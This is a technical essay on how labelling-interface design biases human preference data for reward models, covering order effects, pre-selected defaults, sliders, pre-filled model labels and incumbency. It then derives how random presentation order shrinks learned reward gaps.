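| Source | What people compared | Result | Log-odds for the first response | Does it isolate order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024) | Two texts | First won 36.5%, second 41.6% | −0.13 | No, stronger models may have come second |
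| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, general | Two texts | Mean +0.030 towards the second, on a scale from −3 to +3 | Not convertible | No |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, science and mathematics | Two texts | Mean +0.023 towards the second | Not convertible | No |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, code | Two texts with code | Mean −0.128, towards the first | Not convertible | No |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, other languages | Two texts | Mean +0.042 towards the second | Not convertible | No |
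| Watts and colleagues (2024) | Two texts on a phone | Over 90% of verdicts unchanged after a swap | Between about −0.20 and +0.20 | Yes, but it gives only a limit |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Two texts side by side | A won 49.94% | −0.002 | Only if A was always on the same side |
| Broukhim and colleagues | Text or speech in sequence | First scored 2.6 points lower out of 100 | Not convertible | Yes |
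| Huang and colleagues, musicality | Two music clips | First won 47.6% | −0.10 | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, fidelity | Two music clips | No significant bias | Not given | Yes |
| *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) | Two images, not from AI | γ estimated directly | −0.001 | Yes |

Converting a share of wins to log-odds in this way treats every pair as an exact tie, so it tends to understate the size of γ. For example, a first-response share of 46.7% corresponds to a γ of −0.13 if all the pairs are ties. If the first response is instead better by 1.5 on the log-odds scale in half the pairs and worse by 1.5 in the other half, position has less influence on each pair, and it takes a γ of about −0.22 to produce the same share. Some studies contain more near-ties than others, so their figures would not be strictly comparable even if every study had isolated order.

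Individual raters can also favour one side even when the average effect is near zero. If half the raters add 0.5 to the left-hand response and the other half add 0.5 to the right-hand one, choices between two equally good responses still split evenly overall, but each rater chooses their favoured side 62% of the time. When the order is random, these habits act mostly as noise in the dataset as a whole. They matter more when a developer uses one person's labels to personalise a model, or when a few people supply most of the labels.

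The tie option may explain part of the pattern. The clearest imbalances in text comparisons are in Nvidia's datasets, which made annotators choose. The other text comparisons allowed ties and show little or no overall lean toward either slot, as the guessing account in the previous section predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because stronger models may also have appeared more often in one slot in Nvidia's datasets. The musicality result shows that a lean can remain even when ties are allowed.

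### Do raters favour the first response?

Papers on preference data often state that raters favour the response that comes first. Broukhim and colleagues list this as a known bias in their background section, although their own experiment found the opposite. The paper they cite for it, *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, is about AI judges, which can have strong position biases, but those are not evidence about people.

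Among the human measurements in the table, only the code subset of *HelpSteer3-Preference* clearly leans towards the first response, and it does not isolate order. In the two experiments that isolate order and find a significant effect, people took in the responses one at a time, and the effect favoured the second. The evidence does not establish a direction for two texts on one screen. In Burghardt and colleagues' experiment with two short forum answers, the direction depended on whether the screen showed scores. The first response can still have an advantage on a particular screen, such as Copilot Arena's, where the top suggestion is easier to accept.

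A team that corrects for an assumed bias towards the first response could therefore make its labels worse. Suppose γ is really −0.13 and the team subtracts an assumed bonus of 0.13 from the first response. The first response then has a disadvantage of 0.26, twice the original.

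## Defaults built into the labelling interface

Labelling tools contain defaults that aren't usually called defaults, such as a slider's starting position or a follow-up question attached to only one answer. Most research on defaults concerns other decisions, such as organ donation, pensions and purchases. That research gives good reason to expect an effect in labelling too, but is a poor guide to its size.

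### Why people keep the default

Keeping a default saves effort. If response A is already selected, a rater can check only whether A is acceptable and submit the form without comparing it with B. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, expect this advantage to grow as switching takes more work. Chile, for example, made opting out of organ donation harder by requiring a notarised statement where people had previously only had to tick a box.

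People may also take a default as advice. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) describes an experiment in which shoppers choosing products such as music keyboards were more likely to switch away from the default if they learned that the seller was in financial trouble, apparently because they no longer trusted the seller's recommendation. Raters may likewise defer to a default if they assume that the developer knows which model is better and set the default accordingly.

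Finally, the default can become the reference point for judging the alternatives. *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* explains that people may feel they are losing the default if they choose something else. This effect overlaps with status quo bias. It probably matters less in labelling than in buying, because a rater who rejects response A doesn't give up anything that belongs to her.

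### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. Uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher in the opt-out version (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the difference averaged 27 percentage points.

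The 27 points are the difference between having the default on one side and having it on the other. If two responses are equally good and the default has the same effect in either direction, pre-selecting one raises its share from 50% to about 64%. That is an increase of 0.56 in log-odds, about four times the imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

A default can also shift choices more in one direction than the other. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites an organ donation experiment that included a group with no default. In that group 79% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when donating was the default and 42% when not donating was the default. Relative to no default, the default in favour of donating raised the log-odds of agreeing by 0.19, while the default against it lowered them by 1.65. A team that tested its form with only one of the two responses pre-selected could therefore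 miss most of the effect.

Results also varied widely between studies. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten no significant effect and two a significant reversal. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how far each study's default saved effort, looked like a recommendation or looked like the status quo. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but their effect did not vary with the effort rating. This is weak evidence against a role for effort, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch.

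The pooled figure could be too high if researchers tend to publish only the defaults that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that uses asymmetry in the published results to estimate which studies are missing. The missing studies appeared to be ones with large effects, and adjusting for them raised the estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution, since the studies differ so much.

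A later reanalysis, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), found weaker evidence for nudges after correcting a large collection of studies for that bias. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. One group of nudges changes the structure of the decision, and *How well do nudges work* gives defaults as an example. For this group, the correction cut the average effect from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.12, or to 0.23 when each study contributed only its most precise estimate. The intervals around both corrected estimates run from zero to above 0.4, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided.

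Their table has no separate row for defaults. Chandrashekar and Fillon cite this debate as evidence that 223 default nudges had no pooled effect, but the table does not support a claim that specific.

The correction is disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that it assumes true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If that curve centres near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Under the model, the gap is due to unpublished failures, but the data would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some did a lot. Even under the corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44.

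These figures cover all kinds of nudges, so they don't establish the size of the default effect. Both sides agree that effects vary widely across settings, so a labelling team can't apply a number from this literature to its own interface.

### Pre-selected buttons

Chandrashekar and Fillon ran the experiment that most resembles a labelling form with one option already selected. They asked 1,072 Americans to choose between two imaginary jobs, one paying $600 a week with 20 days of holiday and the other paying $630 with 10. Some participants saw no default. The rest were told that one of the jobs was their current one, and the form had already selected it. The two options appeared in random order, so the default was not tied to a position.

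Half the participants had to say which job they would reject, and the other half which they would choose. Among those choosing, the published odds ratios imply that 70% took the job with the longer holiday when it was the default, and 61% when the better-paid job was the default. This nine-point difference is a third of the average in the meta-analysis and corresponds to a push of about 0.19 in log-odds. The effect is also inconsistent, because 76% took the longer holiday when there was no default, more than when it was the default. In a second scenario, about two medicines, the default had no significant effect.

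Part of the nine points may be an incumbency effect, since the pre-selected job was also the familiar one. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated a 2002 study of whether pre-set answers affect consent to marketing emails. FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failed replication that found no evidence of a default effect.

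### Sliders

Some tools treat a slider's starting position as an answer. According to *Slider Scale*, a help page for the survey product SmartSurvey, the software submits the handle's position when the respondent moves on, even if nobody has touched it. If a preference slider works this way and starts in the middle, a skipped question is recorded as a tie.

In *Where Should I Start?*, Liu and Conrad tested slider starting positions in four web-survey experiments with between 490 and 3,744 people. On scales with 101 points, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. On scales with 21 or seven points, the starting position had no consistent effect. When they hid the handle until the respondent clicked on the scale, few people skipped the questions with shorter scales, but more skipped the 101-point ones. In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*,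 Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) also found that the initial position changed answers in two surveys of students at the University of Trento.

A slider's starting position can influence answers even when nobody skips the question. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025) compared sliders with rows of buttons in six studies. In the first, which Stanford News (2025) describes, everyone had to deselect a "start" button before answering, so both groups began at the same point and nobody could leave the question untouched. People who dragged a slider still gave answers closer to the start than people who clicked a button. Brucks and Levav argue that dragging the handle past each option draws attention to it, so people consider the options near the start first.

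The effect of a slider's starting position on a preference label depends on the layout. A single slider from "A is much better" to "B is much better" pulls answers towards a tie if it starts in the middle, and towards A if it starts at A's end. When each response has its own slider and both start at 50, the two scores will tend to be too close together, so the label will understate how much better one response is.

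### The Tab key in Copilot Arena

The largest imbalance in choices between AI responses comes from Copilot Arena, where Tab accepts the top completion and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Programmers cannot declare a tie, but they can ignore both completions and keep typing.

Between 16 October and 11 November 2024, Chi and colleagues collected over 10,000 votes on nine models. The completion shown on top won 82% of them. The software randomly chose which model's completion went on top, so differences in model quality can't explain this. This is a log-odds of 1.5, more than ten times the imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

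The 82% figure still mixes an order effect with a default effect, because the easier key, Tab, always selects the top position. Programmers are also already used to pressing Tab in tools that show one suggestion at a time.

Either the Tab key or reading order alone could explain why the top completion wins 82% of votes. If programmers press Tab, which accepts the top completion, out of habit in 64% of votes and split the other 36% evenly, the top completion wins 64% + 18% = 82%. It also wins 82% if programmers read from the top and accept the first completion they can use, and both completions are usable in 64% of votes, only the top one in 18% and only the bottom one in 18%.

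Under the habit account, 64% of the votes carry no information about the code. Under the reading-order account, every vote shows that the programmer found the accepted completion usable, but 64% of the votes do not show that the other completion was worse.

In their 2025 paper, Chi and colleagues concluded from the median response time of seven seconds that users were not "just instinctively pressing Tab", and said the timing suggests that users considered both completions. The timing is evidence against pure habit. Half the votes took seven seconds or more, so if 64% of votes were habitual, at least 14% of all votes would have to be both habitual and slow. Users also accepted some models' completions from the bottom position almost twice as often as others', which would not happen if nobody read them. But seven seconds is also enough time to read the top completion, find it good enough and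 never look at the other, so the median response time cannot establish that users considered both.

An experiment could separate the causes by changing which key goes with which position. Half the users would keep the current keys, and the other half would press Tab for the bottom completion and Shift+Tab for the top one. Position would still be random for the models. The accounts then make different predictions:

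| Cause of the imbalance | Top completion's share when Tab accepts the top | Top completion's share when Tab accepts the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | 82% | 18% |
| Reading order only | 82% | 82% |
| Both equally, in log-odds | 82% | 50% |

If the two effects add in log-odds, the top completion's log-odds are γ + k in the first group and γ − k in the second, where γ is the order effect and k is the advantage of the easier key. Half the sum of the two results gives γ, and half the difference gives k. For example, if the top completion won 60% of votes in the second group, its log-odds there would be 0.41, which would make the order effect 0.96 and the key effect 0.56.

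A thousand votes in each group would estimate both effects to within about 0.1, though the estimates would be somewhat less precise because votes from the same user tend to be alike. Copilot Arena collected ten times that many in under four weeks. Habit is a harder problem than collecting votes, because users who have pressed Tab for years would make mistakes at first. Each user should therefore keep one set of keys long enough to learn it, and the screen should show the key beside each completion. A third group could use two unfamiliar shortcuts that are equally easy to press, which would measure the order effect with no advantage for either key.

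The experiment would also have to track how often people vote. By the time of the 2025 paper, Copilot Arena had served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, so programmers usually accepted neither completion. If the new keys annoyed them, they might keep typing instead of voting, and the remaining votes would come from a different mix of people and tasks.

The paper gives the same seven-second median for this larger set of votes. If the set includes the 10,000 votes from the November 2024 analysis, the top completion must have received at least about 70% of all votes, even if every later vote went to the bottom one.

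### Follow-up questions on one answer

A form can also favour one answer by making another take more work. For example, it may require a written explanation only when the rater prefers response B, or only when she declares a tie. After a few pairs, raters know which answers are quicker to give.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with pre-filled labels attributed to a model. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the annotator had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves so that they could control which ones were wrong.

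Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the annotators could also earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one.

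Annotators who had to enter the right value marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They let more errors through, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Overall, they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for annotators' characteristics and time spent. Having to find the right number in the table may have stopped some people from rejecting a suggestion on a vague suspicion.

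The paper's abstract emphasises that the extra work reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. Its results section describes "a weak tendency" to underreport errors, which fits the data better. For preference labels, the direction of the effect matters more than the accuracy figure, because a preference between two responses often has no correct answer to look up. A follow-up question may therefore push raters away from one response without the benefit of making them check.

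### Labels that a model fills in

Beck and colleagues expected annotators to trust the suggestions more if the first three were correct, but found no meaningful difference on the remaining seven tables. The bonus had no clear effect either. However, people with a more favourable view of AI and automation let more wrong suggestions through. The test of early impressions used only three examples, so it is weak evidence about raters who have seen a model be right hundreds of times in a row.

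People corrected 82% of misspelled or invented values and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Pre-filled preference labels may have a similar weakness, because raters can easily see that a response is in the wrong language but may need specialist knowledge to see that its argument fails.

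Every annotator in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can't show how many of these errors they would have made without one. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-filled labels led to more systematic errors, while people labelling from scratch made more random ones. They also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion.

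Suppose a reward model with a slight bias toward long answers pre-selects a winner for each pair. Raters will probably correct it when the long answer is plainly worse, but may leave its choice unchanged when the two answers are nearly tied. The bias then enters the labels used to train the next reward model. Using three raters instead of one will not reveal the bias if all three started from the same pre-selected answer.

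## Advantages for familiar, earlier or existing responses

An existing response can have an advantage because the rater knows its style, because choosing it means keeping what she already has, or because people have had longer to vote for it. The word "incumbency" covers all three of these separate causes. Familiarity can affect even a blind test, whereas reluctance to switch should matter less if the rater's vote doesn't change which model she gets. Extra voting time matters only where votes accumulate, as on a public forum. Psychologists have studied familiarity and the status quo for decades, using made-up words and hypothetical investment decisions. No experiments isolate either effect in preference labels, so the case that they influence those labels rests mostly on analogy.

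### Liking what is familiar

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) argued that people come to like something more just by encountering it repeatedly. He had 72 people read invented words aloud, with each word appearing up to 25 times. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. Each word appeared at different frequencies for different people, so the result was not due to the frequent words sounding nicer. In another experiment, people only looked at characters that resembled Chinese writing, for about two seconds at a time, and the result held for all but one character.

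These people were guessing meanings, not choosing between two responses. Zajonc also describes an experiment closer to that task. Becknell, Wilson and Baird showed women nonsense syllables, some more often than others, then had them choose between boxes of stockings with the syllables as brand names. The women tended to pick the brand whose name they had seen more often.

In Zajonc's data, ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. He used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect for ordinary English words. Going from one exposure to ten raises the natural logarithm by 2.3, but ten more exposures to a word someone has already seen a thousand times raise it by only 0.01. If the same curve applied to an AI model's style, a new model would catch up quickly at first. The rise in ratings from one exposure to ten would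 be a third of the rise from one to a thousand.

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure only up to a point, then falls. Someone who has read a style every day for a year could therefore like it less than they once did. Young (2022) reports that Jason Chow and colleagues found no evidence of the effect for photographs of faces, in either older or younger people.

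*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites the closest evidence from preference labels, research that attributes the narrow range of styles in trained models partly to human preference data favouring familiar text. "Familiar" here means typical writing, so a new model that writes conventionally would benefit as much as an old one. The finding therefore does not establish that raters favour the model they know.

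### Keeping what one already has

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a set of imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a neutral list of options. Others saw the same options with one described as the current arrangement. Pooling the results, the researchers fitted a line:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version.

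On Samuelson and Zeckhauser's fitted line, two equally popular options would split 59% to 41% in favour of the status quo, a shift of 0.36 in log-odds. The same line would result if 17% of people always kept the status quo and everyone else ignored which option was the status quo. An option that only 10% of people would choose from a neutral list would then get 25% as the status quo, whereas a constant shift of 0.36 would raise it to only 14%. If raters behaved this way, incumbency would distort labels on easy pairs as well as near-ties, much like raters who press Tab without reading. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted the line to groups, so it can't establish that any individual chose this way.

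Some of the 59% could also be an order effect, because the status quo option always came first. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) removed this problem by randomising the order of the options. It repeated four of the decisions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, and found the bias in decisions about a road safety budget, investments and college jobs, but little sign of it in the choice of a car's colour. In the budget decision, the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was.

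Wording may explain part of the budget result. The status quo option read "Maintain present budget amounts", while each alternative described a cut to one programme and a matching increase to the other. The status quo option was therefore easier to understand.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car colour result differed because changing the colour takes almost no effort, whereas people may imagine the trouble of moving house for a new job. A rater who compares two unnamed responses is more like the car buyer, since nothing in her life changes if she picks the unfamiliar one. When a company asks a user whether she wants to switch models, she is more like the person with the job offer. We should therefore expect more status quo bias in product trials than in blind labelling. People can become strongly attached to services they already use. Xiao and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,500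 American electricity customers in which around 60% of households preferred their current service to the alternatives, regardless of how reliable it was.

People may also stick to their own earlier choices, which could matter when a rater labels several turns of one conversation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to lease aircraft for an airline for two years, with a good economic forecast for one year and a bad one for the other. Changing the fleet was free. In a version with two fleets, 79% of the students who got the good forecast first kept the same fleet for the second year, as did 86% of those who got the bad one first.

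Those figures overstate the bias, because some students may have thought that one fleet suited both years. A fairer test compares students' choices under a bad forecast. Of those who had just planned for a good year, 57% chose the large fleet, compared with 43% of those making their first decision. With only 28 and 23 students in the groups, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Votes that accumulate over time

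Some reward models learn from votes on public forums, where an older comment has had more time to collect them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built, contains 385,000 preferences from 18 question-and-answer communities on Reddit. Each row has a post and two comments, and the comment with the higher score counts as preferred. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scored comment was written later.

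Suppose someone asks how to keep bread fresh, and one comment appears at 9 am and another at noon. A thousand people read the page before noon and two thousand after, and each reads every comment posted so far. If 4% of readers upvote the early comment, it gets 120 votes. The table shows the outcome for the pair at three levels of quality in the later comment, assuming no downvotes.

| Readers who upvote the later comment | Votes for the early comment | Votes for the later comment | Which comment readers like more | Does SHP keep the pair? |
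|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | 60 | Early | No |
| 5% | 120 | 100 | Later | No |
| 7% | 120 | 140 | Later | Yes |

In the middle row, the early comment has more votes although readers like it less, so a dataset without timestamps would wrongly record it as the winner. The rule prevents this error. In the bottom row, the later comment has more votes even though fewer people read it, so time cannot explain its lead.

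However, SHP also discards the top row, where the early comment really is better. In this example, the later comment needs upvotes from more than 6% of its readers, one and a half times the early comment's rate, for the pair to enter the dataset. The remaining pairs have larger reward gaps on average, but none has an earlier comment beating a later one.

That one-sidedness can create a new bias. Suppose 20% of later comments and 5% of earlier ones refer to other people's answers, and that these references don't affect readers' votes. In 83% of the kept pairs where only one comment makes such a reference, it will be the later one. The later comment is always the winner, so a reward model could learn to favour references to other answers. Randomising which comment goes in column A, as the dataset does, doesn't prevent this, because the references are in the text of the comments.

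The rule also assumes that the later comment had less exposure, which isn't always true. If the site lists popular comments first, a few lucky votes can move a late comment above an equally good early one, and its higher position can then bring it more votes. Older answers on Stack Overflow had the same advantage of position before the site randomised the order of ties. Visible scores can add to the effect. SHP's documentation warns that a high score makes further positive votes more likely, so the totals may differ from those that independent voting would have produced. It suggests training only on pairs in which one score is, for example, at least twice the other. This removes narrow wins, but votes that attract more votes can also produce wide margins.

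According to both the introduction and the description of the time-gap field, the preferred comment is the later one. One line of the documentation has this backwards, describing the preferred comment as written "no later than" the other, so anyone who copies the rule should check its direction.

### Blind and named comparisons

Drinks provide the clearest examples of a brand name reversing a blind preference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recount that consumers, including loyal Coke drinkers, preferred the new recipe for Coca-Cola by a large margin in blind tests. Once both recipes were on sale under their names, the old one outsold the new one by three to one. In 1980, the brewer Schlitz gave 100 committed Budweiser drinkers unmarked cups of both beers on live television, and between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. The beer result may mean only that many of them could not tell the two apart.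 Similarly, when two AI models' answers are nearly tied, raters who see the models' names could choose by name.

The equivalent experiment for preference labels would show two groups of people the same pairs of responses but show only one group the models' names. Evidence of this kind is missing for human raters, and experiments with AI judges have produced conflicting results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight models judging answers to 200 medical questions favoured their own even when the names were hidden, and that revealing the names reduced this preference by about 8%. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that Claude chose its own answers 46.7% of the time without names and 60% of the time with them.

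Neither result shows how people react to names, but they suggest that hiding a name may leave most of a preference in place if the judge is responding to style. The 2025 experiment also included a condition in which the answers carried the wrong names. Repeating this with human raters could separate loyalty to a model's name from a preference for its writing.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI. Almost all of them remembered the label afterwards, but it changed their ratings of the chatbot's warmth by less than about five points out of 100. This is only weak evidence about the effect of a model's name, because people have no habit or loyalty attached to the general label "AI".

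### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints quickly filled a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, some of whom said the change had broken their workflows. A day later, OpenAI announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025).

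The episode shows that people can object strongly to losing a model, but it can't be used to measure a familiarity effect. According to the same statement, a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of a day. Users had also lost the ability to choose a model themselves, and some may have had good reason to think that GPT-4o wrote better. The people who complained were not a random sample of users.

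Blind tests keep a model's name, and the sense of having lost it, from influencing people's choices. Surge AI responded to the backlash with a double-blind evaluation of 850 conversations by 490 paid evaluators. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a site where anyone could choose between unlabelled responses to the same prompt and then learn which model they had favoured. But people in a blind test could still choose GPT-4o's responses either because they are better or because they are familiar.

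Comparing GPT-4o's regular users with people who had never used it would help, although people who liked its style were probably more likely to become regular users. Zajonc describes the same problem with flowers. People may like roses because there are so many, or grow so many because they like them. A model's intended use can also affect votes. Scale AI, which collects votes from everyday chats, found a surprising gap between GPT-5 and its chat version, and notes that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 itself for coding and other work through its developer interface. A model can therefore score higher than its predecessor on benchmarks and still do worse in chat, even if voters have no bias towards the predecessor.

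### Fixed models and rising standards

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that unchanged models got worse ratings as people became used to them, the opposite of what would happen if familiarity made people more generous. They analysed 1.26 million votes cast on the comparison site Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only models with fixed versions. Voters saw answers from two unnamed models and chose the better answer, a tie or "both are bad".

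For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise remained after controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Voters tracked by network address became harsher over time, and those who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that standards changed gradually.

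In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Its estimated change over seven months lay somewhere between a fall of 1.9 points and a rise of the same size. In that time, rejections of both answers became more common by roughly 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, but there were far fewer votes then.

These findings are evidence against the idea that people become more lenient towards AI writing as they see more of it, but they provide little evidence on whether a rater favours a model she knows over one she doesn't. Both models in a pair had been around longer by the time of later votes, so familiarity could have grown for both and cancelled out. The votes were also blind, and Chen and colleagues had no record of which models each voter used elsewhere. Even if voters had become attached to some models and not others, the effects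 could cancel out in the average across pairs.

The study does show a different advantage for responses that raters judged earlier. At 1.71 points a month, rejections rise by about ten points in six months. If a team asks raters in January whether the current model's answers are acceptable, and asks in July about an equally good candidate, the candidate could look worse by roughly ten points. The current model would benefit from January's lower standards even if no rater had seen it before.

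Asking raters to compare the two models directly in July would avoid most of this problem. When a team needs absolute ratings, it can have raters judge some unchanged models again in the same month. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen models, estimating the monthly drift for each model from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting that drift reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

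### Editing an existing draft

When a rater edits a response, the existing text stays unless she changes it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested something similar by asking students to divide water between a town and nearby farms during a drought. The instructions included the amount a previous commissioner had given the town.

| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation students chose (acre-feet) |
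|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the earlier figure by 200,000 raised the students' answers by 47,000, or about a quarter as much. If the length of an edited response behaved the same way, a draft 200 words longer would make the final text about 47 words longer. This is only an analogy, and evidence on the size of the effect in edited preference data is missing. Some of the influence may be reasonable, since a previous allocation can indicate what the town needs and a draft can contain good sentences.

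The draft's effect on the labels depends on which texts are compared. If the dataset pairs the edited text with the original draft, a mistake that the rater left alone appears in both, so the pair doesn't train the reward model to penalise it. The model learns only to treat the rater's changes as improvements, including any she made just to have changed something.

The existing model gains more if the dataset pairs its edited draft with a candidate model's unedited response. If the two original responses were equally good and editing raised the draft's log-odds of being preferred by 0.5, the edited draft would win 62% of the comparisons. The reward model would then learn to favor the phrasing and layout that remained from the existing model's draft, even though a person's edits produced the advantage.

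## What each kind of bias does to a reward model

An order effect does little harm to a reward model when responses are shown in random order, but it can reverse the model's rankings when responses from one source always come first. Default and incumbency effects can reverse the rankings even under random order if they favour a particular kind of text.

### Random order narrows the gaps between scores

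Most reward models are pointwise. They score one response at a time and never see which one the rater saw first. (A pairwise reward model reads both responses together, so it could learn the order effect itself.)

Suppose response A is better than response B by Δ, and the first slot adds γ to the log-odds of whichever response is in it. A wins with probability σ(Δ + γ) when it comes first and σ(Δ − γ) when it comes second. If a coin toss decides the order, A's overall share of wins is

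P(A wins) = ½[σ(Δ + γ) + σ(Δ − γ)].

With enough labels, a pointwise model fits this share and learns a gap equal to the share's log-odds. If the responses are equally good, the two terms add up to 1 and each response wins half the time, whatever γ is. If A is better, its share is always above half. Random order therefore always keeps the better response ahead, but makes its lead look smaller.

The size of the loss for a near-tie follows from the slope of σ. At any point z, the slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is the same at γ and −γ. A small gap Δ therefore moves A's share away from 50% by σ(γ)(1 − σ(γ)) × Δ. Close to 50%, a small change in probability corresponds to a change four times as large in log-odds, so

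learned gap ≈ 4σ(γ)(1 − σ(γ)) × Δ = sech²(γ/2) × Δ,

where sech(z) = 2 / (e^z + e^(−z)). The factor sech²(γ/2) is 1 when γ is zero and falls as γ moves away from zero in either direction, so primacy and recency do equal damage.

For a gap of any size, the exact result is

learned gap = Δ − log[(1 + e^Δ cosh γ) / (e^Δ + cosh γ)],

where cosh γ = (e^γ + e^(−γ)) / 2. As Δ grows, the amount lost levels off at log cosh γ, which is 0.12 when γ is 0.5 and 0.86 when γ is 1.5. Wide gaps lose more in total than near-ties but a smaller fraction.

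| Order effect γ | Fraction of the gap that survives at near-ties | Learned gap when the true gap is 1.5 | Learned gap when the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.23 | 2.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 2.23 |

An order effect as large as the whole imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 0.13, would cost near-ties about 0.4% of their gap.

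A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once with one score per response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. The usual theory assumes that presentation order doesn't affect the labels, so when it does, order is hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. If γ is the same in every pair, a better response has a higher chance of winning against every opponent, so its average is also higher, and the full ranking stays correct along with the verdict on each pair.

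### When the shrinkage matters

If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the effect on the final language model resembles a stronger penalty for leaving the starting model. Developers usually train the language model to raise its scores while paying a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

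starting probability × exp(score / λ).

Multiplying every score by 0.94 has the same effect as dividing λ by 0.94, which makes the penalty about 6% stronger. At γ = 1.5, the penalty would be 68% stronger. Developers choose λ by trial and error, so they may compensate for uniform shrinkage without knowing it.

Checking how often the reward model picks the preferred response would not reveal that its scores have shrunk, because the result depends only on which score is higher. The shrinkage can still slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make progress arbitrarily slow if its scores vary too little among the language model's responses. Shrinking scores to 0.6 of their proper size reduces their variance to 36% of its proper value, though rescaling the scores would restore it.

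Shrinkage that differs by topic is harder to undo. Suppose γ is 1.5 for code, where responses are long, and zero for everything else. The reward model still ranks code responses correctly, but the language model is trained on code as if the penalty were 68% stronger. Lowering λ to compensate would also loosen the penalty on every other topic.

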